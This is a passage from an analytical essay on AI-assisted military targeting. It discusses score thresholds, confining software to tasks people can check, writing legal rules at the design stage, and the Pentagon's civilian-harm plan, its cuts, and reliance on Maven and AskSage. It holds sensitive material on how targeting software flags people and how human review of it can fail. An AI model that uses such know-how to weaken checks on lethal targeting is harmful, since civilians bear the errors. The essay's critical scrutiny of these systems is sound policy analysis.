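Raising the threshold for flagging someone reduces wrong proposals and the reviewers' workload. In the earlier example of an area with 30,000 fighters, software flagged 27,000 of them and 19,400 other people. Suppose a stricter threshold flagged 18,000 fighters and 1,940 others. The share of flagged people who were fighters would rise from 58% to 90%, and the number of files would fall by more than half. But the software would miss 9,000 more fighters. Reviewers would also encounter errors less often, which could make the remaining ones harder to catch.

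A threshold for identifying targets offers no protection if commanders lower it whenever they want more. One Israeli officer said commanders lowered it in Gaza when they ran short of targets. Any change to the threshold should require a new test and a decision by someone who isn't responsible for producing more targets.

The force could instead limit AI to tasks whose output a person can check directly. Software could find tanks in satellite images, retrieve the latest picture of a building, or compare coordinates with the no-strike list. Pavlin noted that people can catch errors in object detection but have much less room to correct a system that selects actions.

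Confining AI to such tasks seems to me the most promising change to the software, because it makes both the second and third premises less likely to hold. If reviewers can see the evidence on the screen, they can more easily resist deferring to the software, and its opacity matters less. The force would have to stop scoring people, or use the scores only to decide whom to investigate, and it could find fewer fighters as a result. Even simple tasks can hide omissions, because a person can quickly check a tank that the software found but not a crowd of civilians that it missed.

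### Moving human judgment earlier

If reviewers can't make a careful judgment in three minutes, people with more time could decide in advance which kinds of target the software may propose, where, on what evidence and above what score. Klaudia Klonowska, an international lawyer on Woodcock's panel, argued that legal advice should begin at the design stage, because target definitions and geographical limits affect later legal decisions.

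Lawyers can debate a rule for a month, test it on old cases and record who approved it. Reviewing rules also puts responsibility on the people who control the system. But a mistake in a rule affects every file. Neil Davison of the ICRC warned the same panel about encoding an unlawful practice, such as treating armed men of a certain age in a certain area as targets.

The main objection is that the people who write the settings can't foresee each case. A War on the Rocks article describes a hypothetical commander responsible for scores of deaths. He is in a compound near an important cultural site, where a force could lawfully attack him, but he is about to leave. He is also in secret ceasefire talks. Settings written months earlier could not have accounted for the talks. The legal judgment of proportionality also depends on facts that nobody can know that early.

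The objection is decisive against rules that authorise strikes in advance without a later judgment, but much weaker against rules that forbid strikes. A rule such as "Do not strike a home unless somebody has seen the target enter it in the past hour" can prevent mistakes even if nobody has foreseen everything else that might matter. A person would still have to judge the cases that met the condition. Deciding some questions early can reduce that person's work, but it can't establish who is in the house at the time of the strike.

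### What the Pentagon adopted and dropped

The American military had begun to adopt several of these measures under a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. The plan was also meant to reduce misidentification of targets and the effects of cognitive bias.

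In May 2026 the Pentagon's internal watchdog published an evaluation of the plan (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The Army had reopened a school for red teams in 2023, and the Joint Special Operations Command had developed training on cognitive bias and made it part of rehearsals and preparation for deployment. But the Pentagon had not fully achieved any of the plan's 11 objectives by the deadline at the end of September 2025.

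Slow hiring and poor guidance had caused delays from the start. In February 2025, the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army proposed major cuts. Hegseth had not formally announced a decision by April 2026, but much of the work had stopped anyway. The Army stopped funding red-team instructors and a database on civilian harm, and many specialists left or moved to other jobs. Users who tested the database had found it unusable.

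One finding directly relevant to how a reviewer should treat a score was that the Joint Staff had added standard terms for levels of confidence throughout its doctrine, but had not set the level officers need before they may treat a target as positively identified. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had required only common terminology. Without a common level, two commands could reach different decisions about whether the same intelligence was good enough for positive identification.

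The inspector general recommended that the Joint Staff provide sample policies on identification and training on bias, and that the Pentagon plan how to comply with the laws on civilian harm. Both recommendations remained unresolved. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, saw no need for a compliance plan and replied that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the law requires, still had full-time staff.

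The Pentagon's civilian harm reduction staff shrank from 40 to nine during 2025, and Central Command's team fell from ten to one, according to Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises reporting by The Intercept. Service members now use Maven and another AI system, AskSage, to assess the civilian environment around targets. This may be faster, but it could remove an independent check if Maven supplies both the proposed target and the assessment of who lives nearby.

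The Intercept (2026) reported that a former head of harm assessments at the centre called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security raised doubts about the office's political independence, but noted that many of the findings matched earlier research by the advocacy group CIVIC. If the report is biased as these critics suspect, the losses are probably larger than reported.

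Current and former officials told Allam that the plan would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm. But nobody had properly assessed the benefits of the measures that the cuts ended, because the Pentagon had rejected a 2024 recommendation from the Government Accountability Office to set goals and metrics for evaluating the plan's effect.

Rose and Allam (2026) reported in August that the backlash over civilian deaths might lead to a partial restoration of the civilian-protection program (*Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*).
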